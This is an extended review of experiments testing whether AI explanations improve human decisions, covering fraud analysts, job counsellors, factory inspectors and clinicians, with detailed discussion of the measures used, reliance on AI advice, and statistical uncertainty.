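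Eight of the 11 students preferred the AI whose explanations used similar photographs, nine said they trusted it more, and ten found it easier to understand. Only 37% of the people who did the same task online preferred it. The students' answers were closer to those in the proxy task, where 62% preferred it. If the true share were 37%, eight or more of 11 people would prefer that AI only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference from the online result.

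Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the difference. People who have to speak while deciding need something to say, so they may talk through the explanation. If so, thinking aloud would be a form of cognitive forcing and would make a decision task more like a proxy task. Several participants did say that the ingredient lists made them think more, and people in the proxy task had complained of the same thing.

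The session had no silent group, so it can't test this idea. The students also differed from the crowdworkers in age and education, and probably in how much they enjoy working things out. A researcher was present, and the students may have expected to justify their answers afterwards. Any of these factors could have made them look harder at the explanations, even without thinking aloud.

Some evidence suggests that the type of participant is not the whole explanation. Crowdworkers also preferred the photographs when the proxy task made them pay attention, so the preference is not limited to graduate students. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, students and crowdworkers agreed about which models were easier to use. But participants could not ignore the model in either task, and students and crowdworkers may differ mainly in how they behave when they can ignore it.

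The session's results also differed from the experiment's on how people handled the AI's mistakes. Online, people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers when they had photographs. In the laboratory, participants accepted wrong answers more often when photographs accompanied them, even though many said that photographs made errors easier to spot. Some didn't notice that the plate differed from the four examples, and others thought it was close enough. Buçinca and colleagues give no counts for this, but the laboratory finding means that the session can't explain the main advantage of photographs in the experiment.

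### Does thinking aloud change what people do?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether thinking aloud changes how people think, and much of the answer depends on what the researcher asks for. Ericsson and Simon hold that simply voicing thoughts doesn't change the order in which they occur. People asked to explain their thoughts also have to find reasons, put them in order and check that a listener could follow, which often changes how well they do, usually for the better. In one experiment Ericsson and Simon cite, students who had to explain a text to themselves understood and remembered it better than students who did not.

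Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined the results of experiments that compared people who spoke with people who worked silently. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard's summary, people who only voiced their thoughts took longer than those who worked silently but performed about as well (47 studies, 1,995 participants). When people also had to explain their thoughts, their performance changed (27 other studies, 875 participants).

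This doesn't necessarily count against Buçinca and colleagues' suspicion. They asked people to voice their thoughts while deciding, but the speech they quote is full of reasons. One participant noted that nuts are high in fat and so is dairy, and concluded, "so I agree with that". This is closer to explaining than to saying "carry the 2", and Buçinca and colleagues describe no practice tasks to discourage it. Hertzum and Holmegaard note that people who test software usually run think-aloud sessions loosely and ask for opinions and reasons, which is known to affect behaviour.

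Also, the average over 47 studies measures how well people perform, whereas the puzzle in the meal study is mainly about which AI they preferred. And participants in a typical psychology experiment have to think about the problem whether they speak or not. People can ignore an explanation beside an AI's answer, so speaking could affect whether they read it at all. Later work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos makes this plausible, since steps that made people stop and think changed how often they accepted bad suggestions. But having to respond does not guarantee careful thought. Kaur and colleagues' participants had a researcher watching and questions to answer, and many still took the charts at face value.

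Thinking aloud can also affect performance on particular tasks even if its average effect is zero. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that it raised older adults' scores on a test of reasoning about patterns. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite an experiment in which it lowered people's success on spatial problems but not on verbal ones, and others in which describing a face made it harder to recognise. Comparing a plate with four photographs is partly a visual task, so talking might have made the students worse at noticing a mismatch. That would fit their acceptance of the AI's mistakes, but nobody has tested it.

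The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. A researcher could test it by randomly assigning both students and crowdworkers to work silently, voice their thoughts, or explain them, and then asking which AI they prefer. If the silent students also chose the photographs, talking would not be the cause.

### When the methods agree, and when they don't

Agreement between what participants say and how they score is evidence of construct validity. If people who score well also describe the model correctly, the score is more likely to reflect understanding than luck or a trick. Agreement is much weaker evidence of external validity, because both methods usually use the same task, which may not resemble real work.

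When a think-aloud session and a crowdsourced experiment disagree about preferences or error rates, the experiment deserves more weight because it has more participants and most people work silently. The session provides evidence about strategies that the experiment lacks, but a strategy that only three people describe is still a hypothesis until someone tests it with more people.

Neither method recreates the conditions of a job, such as pressure, in a laboratory task. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment that raised the stakes of an ordinary low-stakes task. Depending on the circumstances, pressure made people better or worse at relying on the AI's advice when they should, and explanations sometimes offset the harm.

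Thinking aloud can also affect how people handle interruptions. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a finding that emergency doctors are interrupted about 16 times an hour. In their own experiment, 32 people broke number codes, and half of the group thought aloud. In some rounds, a second task interrupted participants every 15 to 25 seconds. The effect of thinking aloud on how many codes people solved depended on the kind of interruption, and those thinking aloud took longer to respond to interruptions. A think-aloud session in a busy workplace could therefore distort the behaviour the researcher wants to observe.

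People at work also know their data and models. Kaur and colleagues studied practising data scientists using real tools, but the participants had not collected the data or built the model, and they rated their familiarity with the data set at 2 out of 7. Someone who had filled in the missing ages would probably have recognised the jump at 38. After using the same charts every week for a year, a data scientist might also have stopped looking at them. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that only a longer study could show how such habits develop.

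## What changed when fraud analysts were tested under working conditions?

Explanations did not measurably improve professional fraud analysts' decisions in an experiment modelled closely on their job, and two of the three kinds of explanation made the analysts slower. In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, the researchers had attributed some improvement in accuracy to explanations. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured decision quality. The second experiment changed too many other things at once to identify what caused the rest.

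Both experiments used orders from a large online retailer, where a model scores each order for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the orders in between, so they see the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three analysts who already used the system past orders whose true outcomes were known. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each order, such as the billing address and the time since the customer's last purchase. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they saw the score with an explanation.

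The explanations came from LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
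| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |

Half the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Analysts worked faster with the score but were apparently less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. The paper's abstract reports this recovery as an improvement, but no explanation made a statistically significant difference compared with the score alone.

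The drop in accuracy from 62 to 51% also came partly from a higher share of fraud in the second stage. The published error rates imply that 92 of the 200 orders in the first stage were fraudulent, compared with 104 of 196 in the second. The analysts approved about three-quarters of the orders in both stages, so they made more mistakes when more of the orders were fraudulent. With equal shares of fraud, the drop would have been about 7 points instead of 11.

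### A test closer to the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, went back to the same retailer, model and analysts. Four members of the team had also worked on the first experiment. They argue that a realistic test of explanations has four requirements:

1. People do the real task, and the researchers score it by what the organisation is trying to achieve.
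2. The data come from the place where people will use the model.
3. The participants are people who do the task for a living.
4. The design can isolate what the explanation adds, which takes suitable comparison groups, enough data and a sound analysis.

The last requirement is easy to miss. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a study of anaesthetists that compared doctors working alone with doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation, but included no group that saw only the prediction. Jesus and colleagues did include a prediction-only condition. Their experiment fell short mainly on the first two requirements, because they artificially raised the share of fraud and counted all mistakes as equally bad.

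The second experiment made these changes:

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent orders | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measure of a good decision | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost through mistakes |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each kind | 500 |
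| Control explanations | None | Random and irrelevant |
| Questions to analysts | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

In their normal work, analysts can escalate an order to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. The control explanations were placebos that listed either randomly chosen features or useless facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

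### Putting a price on mistakes

A retailer loses far more by shipping goods to a thief than by turning away a customer who can pay with another card. To account for this, Amarasinghe and colleagues scored decisions by percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

PDR = 1 − (realised revenue ÷ possible revenue)

Possible revenue is what the retailer would earn if every decision were right. For an order worth v dollars, the researchers valued the four possible outcomes as follows:

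- *Approving a legitimate order* earns 4v, made up of the sale itself and 3v in expected later purchases.
- *Declining a legitimate order* earns 3.2v on average. The researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's later purchases, so the mistake costs 0.8v.
- *Declining a fraudulent order* earns and loses nothing.
- *Approving a fraudulent order* loses 3v, to cover the goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

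Suppose an analyst reviews three legitimate orders and one fraudulent order, each worth $100. The possible revenue is 3 × $400 = $1,200. One wrong decision leaves the analyst with 75% accuracy, but the regret depends on which order it involves. If the analyst declines one legitimate order and gets the rest right, the retailer receives $1,120, and the regret is 80 ÷ 1,200, or 6.7%. If the analyst approves all four orders, the retailer receives $900, and the regret is 300 ÷ 1,200, or 25%.

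(The paper sets the weight for a missed fraud at −3 but adds it to the losses in its expanded formula, which would make missing a fraud reduce the regret. In that formula the weight has to be +3 to agree with the definition above.)

Accuracy is an especially poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. With 15% fraud, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, and the analysts did not reach 85% in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, approving everything would produce a regret of about 13%. The analysts' regret was between 8.9% and 11.6%, so by that measure their checking helped.

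The cost figures are partly guesswork. In a longer preprint of the paper (2023), the researchers explain that customers returned an average of 2.3 times within a year, and that they rounded this up to three purchases over the longer term. They had no data on how often a declined customer pays another way, so they assumed half the time. They also settled the figures after the experiment, with the analysts' advice. That would be worrying if the conclusion depended on the figures, but it does not seem to. The team recalculated the regret with many other combinations of figures, including a missed fraud costing anywhere from one to six times the order's value, and never found a significant difference between conditions.

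### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
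| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts significantly more accurate, but regret hardly changed. They declined fewer legitimate orders, a mistake that costs less than missing fraud, and they missed about as much fraud as before.

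The score also cut the average time per order by 28 seconds, but most of that saving depends on the researchers' assumption that each escalation adds ten minutes of a senior analyst's work. Escalations fell from 5.9 to 2.2% of orders, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. The analysts' own reviewing time fell by only about six seconds, from roughly 44 to 38. The score would save much less time at a retailer where escalation takes two minutes.

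Compared with the score alone, TreeSHAP added about 16 seconds, TreeInterpreter about 14, and LIME six, though the LIME difference was not statistically significant. Excluding the assumed time for escalations, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter each added ten or eleven seconds of reviewing, and random features added about the same. This suggests the analysts spent the extra reviewing time reading another list, regardless of what was on it.

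The extra reading did not lead to better decisions. No explanation significantly changed regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone, and the control explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy either. The researchers suspect that the model picks up the same warning signs as the analysts, in which case an explanation would mostly repeat what they had already noticed.

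The analysts were still more confident when they had explanations. They gave their confidence the top rating on 24% of orders with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the worst regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the same analysts had rated LIME the least helpful for working quickly. Jesus and colleagues thought this was because its explanations varied so little: one feature appeared in 90% of them.

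The analysts could tell sensible explanations from meaningless ones, since they were less confident with random and irrelevant features than with the real methods, but their regret was about the same with both. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people were about as satisfied with placebos as with useful explanations. The analysts' professional experience may account for the difference, or the fraud study's controls may have been easier to recognize as meaningless.

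### Which changes made the difference?

The clearest reversal between the two experiments was in the effect of the model's score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. The results on explanations were closer than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusions "drastically different" from those of the first experiment. They state that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but the gain over the score alone was not significant in either experiment.

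Some of the new findings can be traced to specific choices in the study design. The score improved accuracy but not regret, and because both are calculated from the same decisions, only the choice of measure could explain the difference. The researchers could compare confidence with and without explanations because they asked the same questions in every condition. Comparing real explanations with meaningless ones became possible only once a study included the meaningless ones.

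The new measure and the lower fraud rate alone do not explain the reversal. If we apply the 15% fraud rate and the new costs to the error rates from the first experiment, treating all orders as equal in value, regret is about 11.6% with the order details, 13.8% with the score, and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations. The score alone is still worst, and adding explanations still seems to undo most or all of that increase in regret. So either the analysts behaved differently the second time, or chance produced at least one of the two patterns.

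In the first experiment, analysts who saw only the order details declined about a quarter of the orders, although half were fraudulent. In the second they declined 22%, although the fraud rate was less than a third as high. They seem to have expected about as much fraud as they usually see, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected. This would explain why they missed so much fraud in the first experiment, but not why they did worse when they saw the score.

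The option to escalate may also have affected the results, because it let analysts avoid deciding the cases they found hardest, and the regret calculation counts every escalated order as correctly decided. The analysts also had more experience by then, since they had worked with the scores and all three kinds of explanation in the first experiment. To separate these influences, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by giving analysts batches with 15% and 50% fraud while keeping everything else the same.

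Larger samples made a slowdown easier to detect, but they can't fully explain it. In the first experiment, analysts took only about one second longer with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, and slightly less time with TreeInterpreter. The assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes accounts for four to six seconds of the later slowdown, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

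With only three analysts, the researchers had to randomly assign orders, rather than people, to conditions. All three analysts went through the stages in the same sequence: details, then the score, then the explanations. The explanations began with TreeSHAP and ended with the meaningless ones.

Practice could therefore explain some of the speedup that seemed to come from the score, but it doesn't explain the later slowdown well, since practice should make people faster. Still, TreeSHAP may have looked worse than the other methods because the analysts had not yet learned to skip unhelpful explanations. Growing familiarity might also have raised their confidence, but it can't be the only cause, because confidence fell again with the meaningless explanations at the end.

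Rotating the order would have helped, even with three people. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 security analysts and 12 students judged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Each participant used all four, in counterbalanced order.

Reviewing 500 orders per condition provides reasonable evidence of how these three analysts work, but little evidence of how others would. The researchers checked that differences in the analysts' average speed had not caused the slowdown, but that check can't show whether a less experienced analyst would gain more from an explanation. The three were all the analysts available for this work, so the result may describe this operation fairly well. Recruiting more is difficult, and Chen and Talwalkar mention that the analysts had to take time away from their regular work to participate.

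The experiment also differed from the analysts' usual job. The orders were historical, so no mistake cost anyone money. One analyst said the work was much less stressful than usual because there were fewer orders to review. Managers normally tell analysts what to prioritise, and the priorities change with the client and the season, but the experiment scored every order by the same formula.

The lack of feedback may be the most important difference. At work, analysts learn how well they are doing and which orders they got wrong, but in the experiment they never found out whether following an explanation had been a good idea. One analyst said that when explanations didn't make sense, they stopped using them and worked faster. Another checked each explanation carefully and expected to speed up after coming to trust them. The researchers propose giving analysts a training period and a performance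 review with each kind of explanation, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards.

The analysts also suggested improvements. They wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier orders and whether it matched their team's usual reasoning. One wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. The experiment tested three ways of listing features, so its results don't rule out a benefit from designs like these. The results also don't show whether explanations would help with orders the model is more certain about.

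### Finding no benefit and showing there is none

Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the second experiment, later summarised it and their document-matching study by writing that existing explanation methods are "not useful for decision-making". This goes further than the fraud results allow. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner warn in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference, because a study may be too small or its data too variable to detect a real one.

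Regret in the fraud experiment is very uncertain because it depends on a few missed frauds. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders. A rough calculation from the published error rates, again treating orders as equal in value, gives a margin of error of at least 2.5 percentage points for the difference between two conditions. TreeSHAP's regret was 0.8 points higher than the score's, so its true effect could range from a reduction of more than 1.5 points to an increase of more than 3. A reduction of 1.5 points would save about a sixth of the revenue lost to mistakes, enough to matter to a retailer. The researchers reported the experiment's power to detect differences in time, but not in regret.

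The share of fraud caught was about ten percentage points lower with each real explanation than with the score alone. This might be a sign of harm, but with so few frauds, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. All three explanation methods had slightly worse regret than the score alone, so a large benefit looks unlikely, though a modest one is still possible. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) tested the same kinds of explanation on fraud, but with simulated users, which raises separate questions.

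Tomek and colleagues describe how to test whether an effect is too small to matter. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, such as half a point of regret, then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within that limit in either direction, they can conclude that any effect is negligible. If it extends further, as it would here, the result is inconclusive.

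Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) ran such a test on a simpler task in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They showed 102 students cases in which a model had predicted a high income and asked whether the prediction was right. Each student judged ten cases with the model's confidence score, then again with a SHAP explanation added. Accuracy was 59% without the explanation and 61% with it, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five points.

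That is stronger evidence of no meaningful benefit than the fraud experiment provides, but it comes from students doing a task with only five features. The design also made a small difference more likely, because students had already committed to an answer before seeing the explanation and could keep it. Weerts and colleagues removed this problem in a second experiment, where 57 people, mostly graduate students, saw half the cases with an explanation from the start and half without. They again found no significant difference in accuracy, but the explanations changed what people paid attention to. In one case, 11 of the 29 people who saw an explanation mentioned a pupil's absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw none.

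## Do explanations help doctors, factory inspectors and other professionals?

Explanations have clearly helped professionals in some experiments, but adding one to an AI's prediction has more often made no measurable difference. The largest gain came from factory workers who used heat maps to find faults in circuit boards. In a trial at job centres, explanations seem to have made counsellors' assessments of real clients less accurate.

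### Real users and real work

A study of professionals has real users, but not necessarily a real workflow. In a real workflow, people make decisions as part of their job, with their usual information and interruptions, and the decisions have consequences. The fraud analysts judged old orders, so their mistakes cost nobody money.

Studies of the same kind of user can involve very different workflows. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, using tables and graphs on a screen that resembled British hospital records. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors chose the same two doses in a simulated ward, where they examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the nurse. The simulated ward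 is much closer to the job, but neither study had a patient who could get worse.

Studies in real workflows are rare in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and the rest were surveys or laboratory simulations. Of the 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This tally counts small and large studies equally, so it can't show how big the average effect is.

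In some fields, researchers have hardly begun to test explanations on users. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in small clinics, and none examined whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) list the lack of evidence from prospective trials as one of the critical gaps in their field.

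### Three experiments outside the laboratory

The job-centre trial took place at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must assess each newly registered unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave 156 counsellors at six job centres a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. At three randomly chosen centres, counsellors also saw a SHAP explanation that listed six features behind the rating. All the counsellors could keep the model's rating or change it. The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and the researchers collected the clients' outcomes in December 2021.

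The main analysis covered 5,728 cases the model had rated as high risk. Explanations lowered the accuracy of the counsellors' final ratings by 3.5 percentage points, and by a further 10.4 points if the list of features included a college education. The model associated a college education with higher risk, but the counsellors seem to have believed the opposite. Wan and colleagues inferred this because counsellors at the centres without explanations tended to lower the ratings of people who had been to college. Most of the extra loss in accuracy came from cases in which counsellors overruled the model. The researchers suggest that the list made the disagreement obvious to counsellors and distracted them from the rest of the case.

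An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), found that counsellors were more confident in a rating when the explanation listed features they already considered important. That extra confidence was unwarranted, because matching someone's beliefs doesn't make a prediction more accurate.

With only three centres on each side, an existing difference between the centres could have produced the 3.5-point gap. That is a less likely explanation for the 10.4-point effect, which depends on differences within the centres between cases that had college education on the list and cases that didn't. The trial's timing may matter more, because it ran into the first months of the covid-19 pandemic. In cases the model had rated as high risk, final ratings made in 2020 were about eight points more accurate than those made in 2019. If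 jobs were unusually scarce, lowering a graduate's rating would have been a mistake more often than usual. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the counsellors' beliefs could have improved their decisions in other circumstances.

Decisions also had real consequences in an experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that half of the decisions came with advice from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with advice from a machine-learning model that employees could not easily follow,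 which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

Employees accepted more advice from the algorithm they could not understand than from the simple one, and they performed better with it. When they overruled the simple algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less. In interviews, employees described making up stories to explain the simple algorithm's suggestions, then rejecting the suggestions because of those stories. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting.

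The experiment does not isolate the effect of interpretability. The two algorithms used different data, whereas the clear and black-box models in the apartment experiments gave the same prices. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex algorithm. Brown reports that the researchers attribute its higher acceptance to both the colleagues' involvement and the model's opacity. The Tapestry result is good evidence that people may reject advice they think they understand, but weak evidence about what would happen if the company added explanations to its complex model.

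Written reasons can also persuade people without informing them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 volunteers screen 48 real entries to a competition for health innovations. They worked without advice, with pass-or-fail advice from the language model GPT-4, or with the same kind of advice and a written rationale. Screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

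A subjective judgement about a competition entry has no correct answer, so the 12-point increase measures influence rather than decision quality. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), concludes that the rationales increased reliance on the AI instead of strengthening people's own judgement.

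### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The strongest positive results come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees had up to 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them faulty. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the fault might be.

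The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards workers approved and the share of faulty boards they rejected. A worker who approved every board would get 50%. Workers who saw only the quality score reached 88.6%, and those who also saw the heat map reached 96.3%. Workers caught 82% of the faulty boards without the heat map and 93% with it. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

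Most of this gain came from workers agreeing with the AI more often when it was right. Judging from its published scores, the AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of these mistakes, compared with 86.4% for the other group, a difference of about half a board per person. They also agreed with 98.6% of the AI's correct judgements, compared with 93.5% for the other group, a difference of about ten boards per person.

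The task closely copied the real job, with a similar interface and ordinary pay. But nobody shipped or scrapped a board because of these decisions, and faults were more common than usual. The researchers also excluded the variations of a normal working day so that everyone worked under identical conditions. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves open whether the gain would last through a noisy shift or months of use.

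Senoner and colleagues then tested 113 American radiologists online with 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. Their decisions did not affect patients either. Radiologists who saw only the AI's score had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and those who also saw a heat map had 83.8%. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came entirely from false alarms, which fell from about 14 to 10 among the 43 X-rays without a lesion.

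The heat maps did not help the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists who saw them overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those who did not. The AI was wrong on only five X-rays, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement seen in the factory.

### Moles, brain scans and breathing problems

Other doctors have gained less from explanations. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They worked first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features that suggested melanoma, such as black dots at the edge, and outlined them in the photograph.

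The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice, since everyone went through the stages in the same order. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without an explanation and 68% with one, a difference that could also be due to chance.

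A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant gain of 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. The first study's estimate of 0.9 points is compatible with this, since its published figures imply a margin of error of about two points either way. A benefit of one to three points is a reasonable guess for this kind of explanation, at least on photographs.

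Neurosurgeons showed a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that influenced its prediction. The gain from adding the highlights was again not significant.

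If these researchers had compared only the first and last stages, they would have found gains of seven points for melanoma and six for brain scans, and readers might have attributed those gains to the explanations. The study of anaesthetists allows only this comparison, because it had no prediction-only group. It tested Prescience, a system by Lundberg and colleagues (2018). As *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes, Prescience predicts the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall and lists the likely causes.

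All these results concern AI that is usually right. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI with a systematic fault. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in each patient. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard AI and three with a biased one. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps that explained the AI's predictions.

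| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, which was not a significant improvement. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so even at the top of the range, more than a third of the lost accuracy is not recovered.

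The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. US regulators have called for transparent AI so that clinicians can review its reasoning, but these results suggest that showing clinicians evidence of a fault isn't enough to make them act on it. However, the cases were written descriptions, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

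### Why the results differ

An explanation can stop people from overruling an AI that is right, or help them notice that it is wrong. Some experiments measured these effects separately. In one, *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an incentive to get them right. The table shows how much the explanation changed the share of correct decisions, in percentage points, compared with the AI's advice alone.

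| Study and participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | +5.1 | +10.5 |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | +4.3 | −4.6 |

(The figures for hospital clinicians compare the standard and biased AIs, which is not quite the same as right and wrong answers.)

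When the AI was right, all four groups did at least slightly better with explanations. When it was wrong, only the factory workers clearly benefited. Jackson and colleagues also found three studies in which explanations made clinicians do worse when the AI gave incorrect advice.

The factory workers may have succeeded because they could check the explanation. If the heat map marked a spot on the board, they could compare it with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A job counsellor who reads that a college education raises a client's risk of unemployment can't check this by observing the client. A heat map on an X-ray can be checked only in part, since it shows where the AI found something but not what it found. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

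This account is still a conjecture, because the studies differ in many ways besides how easy their explanations were to check. The melanoma results also count against a simple version of it. Chanda and colleagues designed their explanations to name recognisable features and show where they were, yet the benefit was small at best. A better test would give the same professionals the same images with explanations that differ only in how easy they are to check.

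Researchers have examined the effect of skill more directly, with mixed results. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, clinicians more experienced at examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with crowdworkers, who gained 6.3 points from heat maps, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7. The factory workers' experience therefore can't have been the main reason the heat maps helped. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, and another in which the experts who found explanations useful performed worse. Since researchers can't assign expertise at random, any of these differences could be due to something else about the people, such as their attitude to AI.

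The average benefit of explanations depends on how often the AI errs, even if people respond to each piece of advice in the same way. In Khanna and colleagues' results, explanations added 4.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.6 when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about 3.4 points. With one that is right half the time, the gain and loss would nearly cancel. Applying the measured effects to other error rates is a guess, because people who often see mistakes may become more careful.

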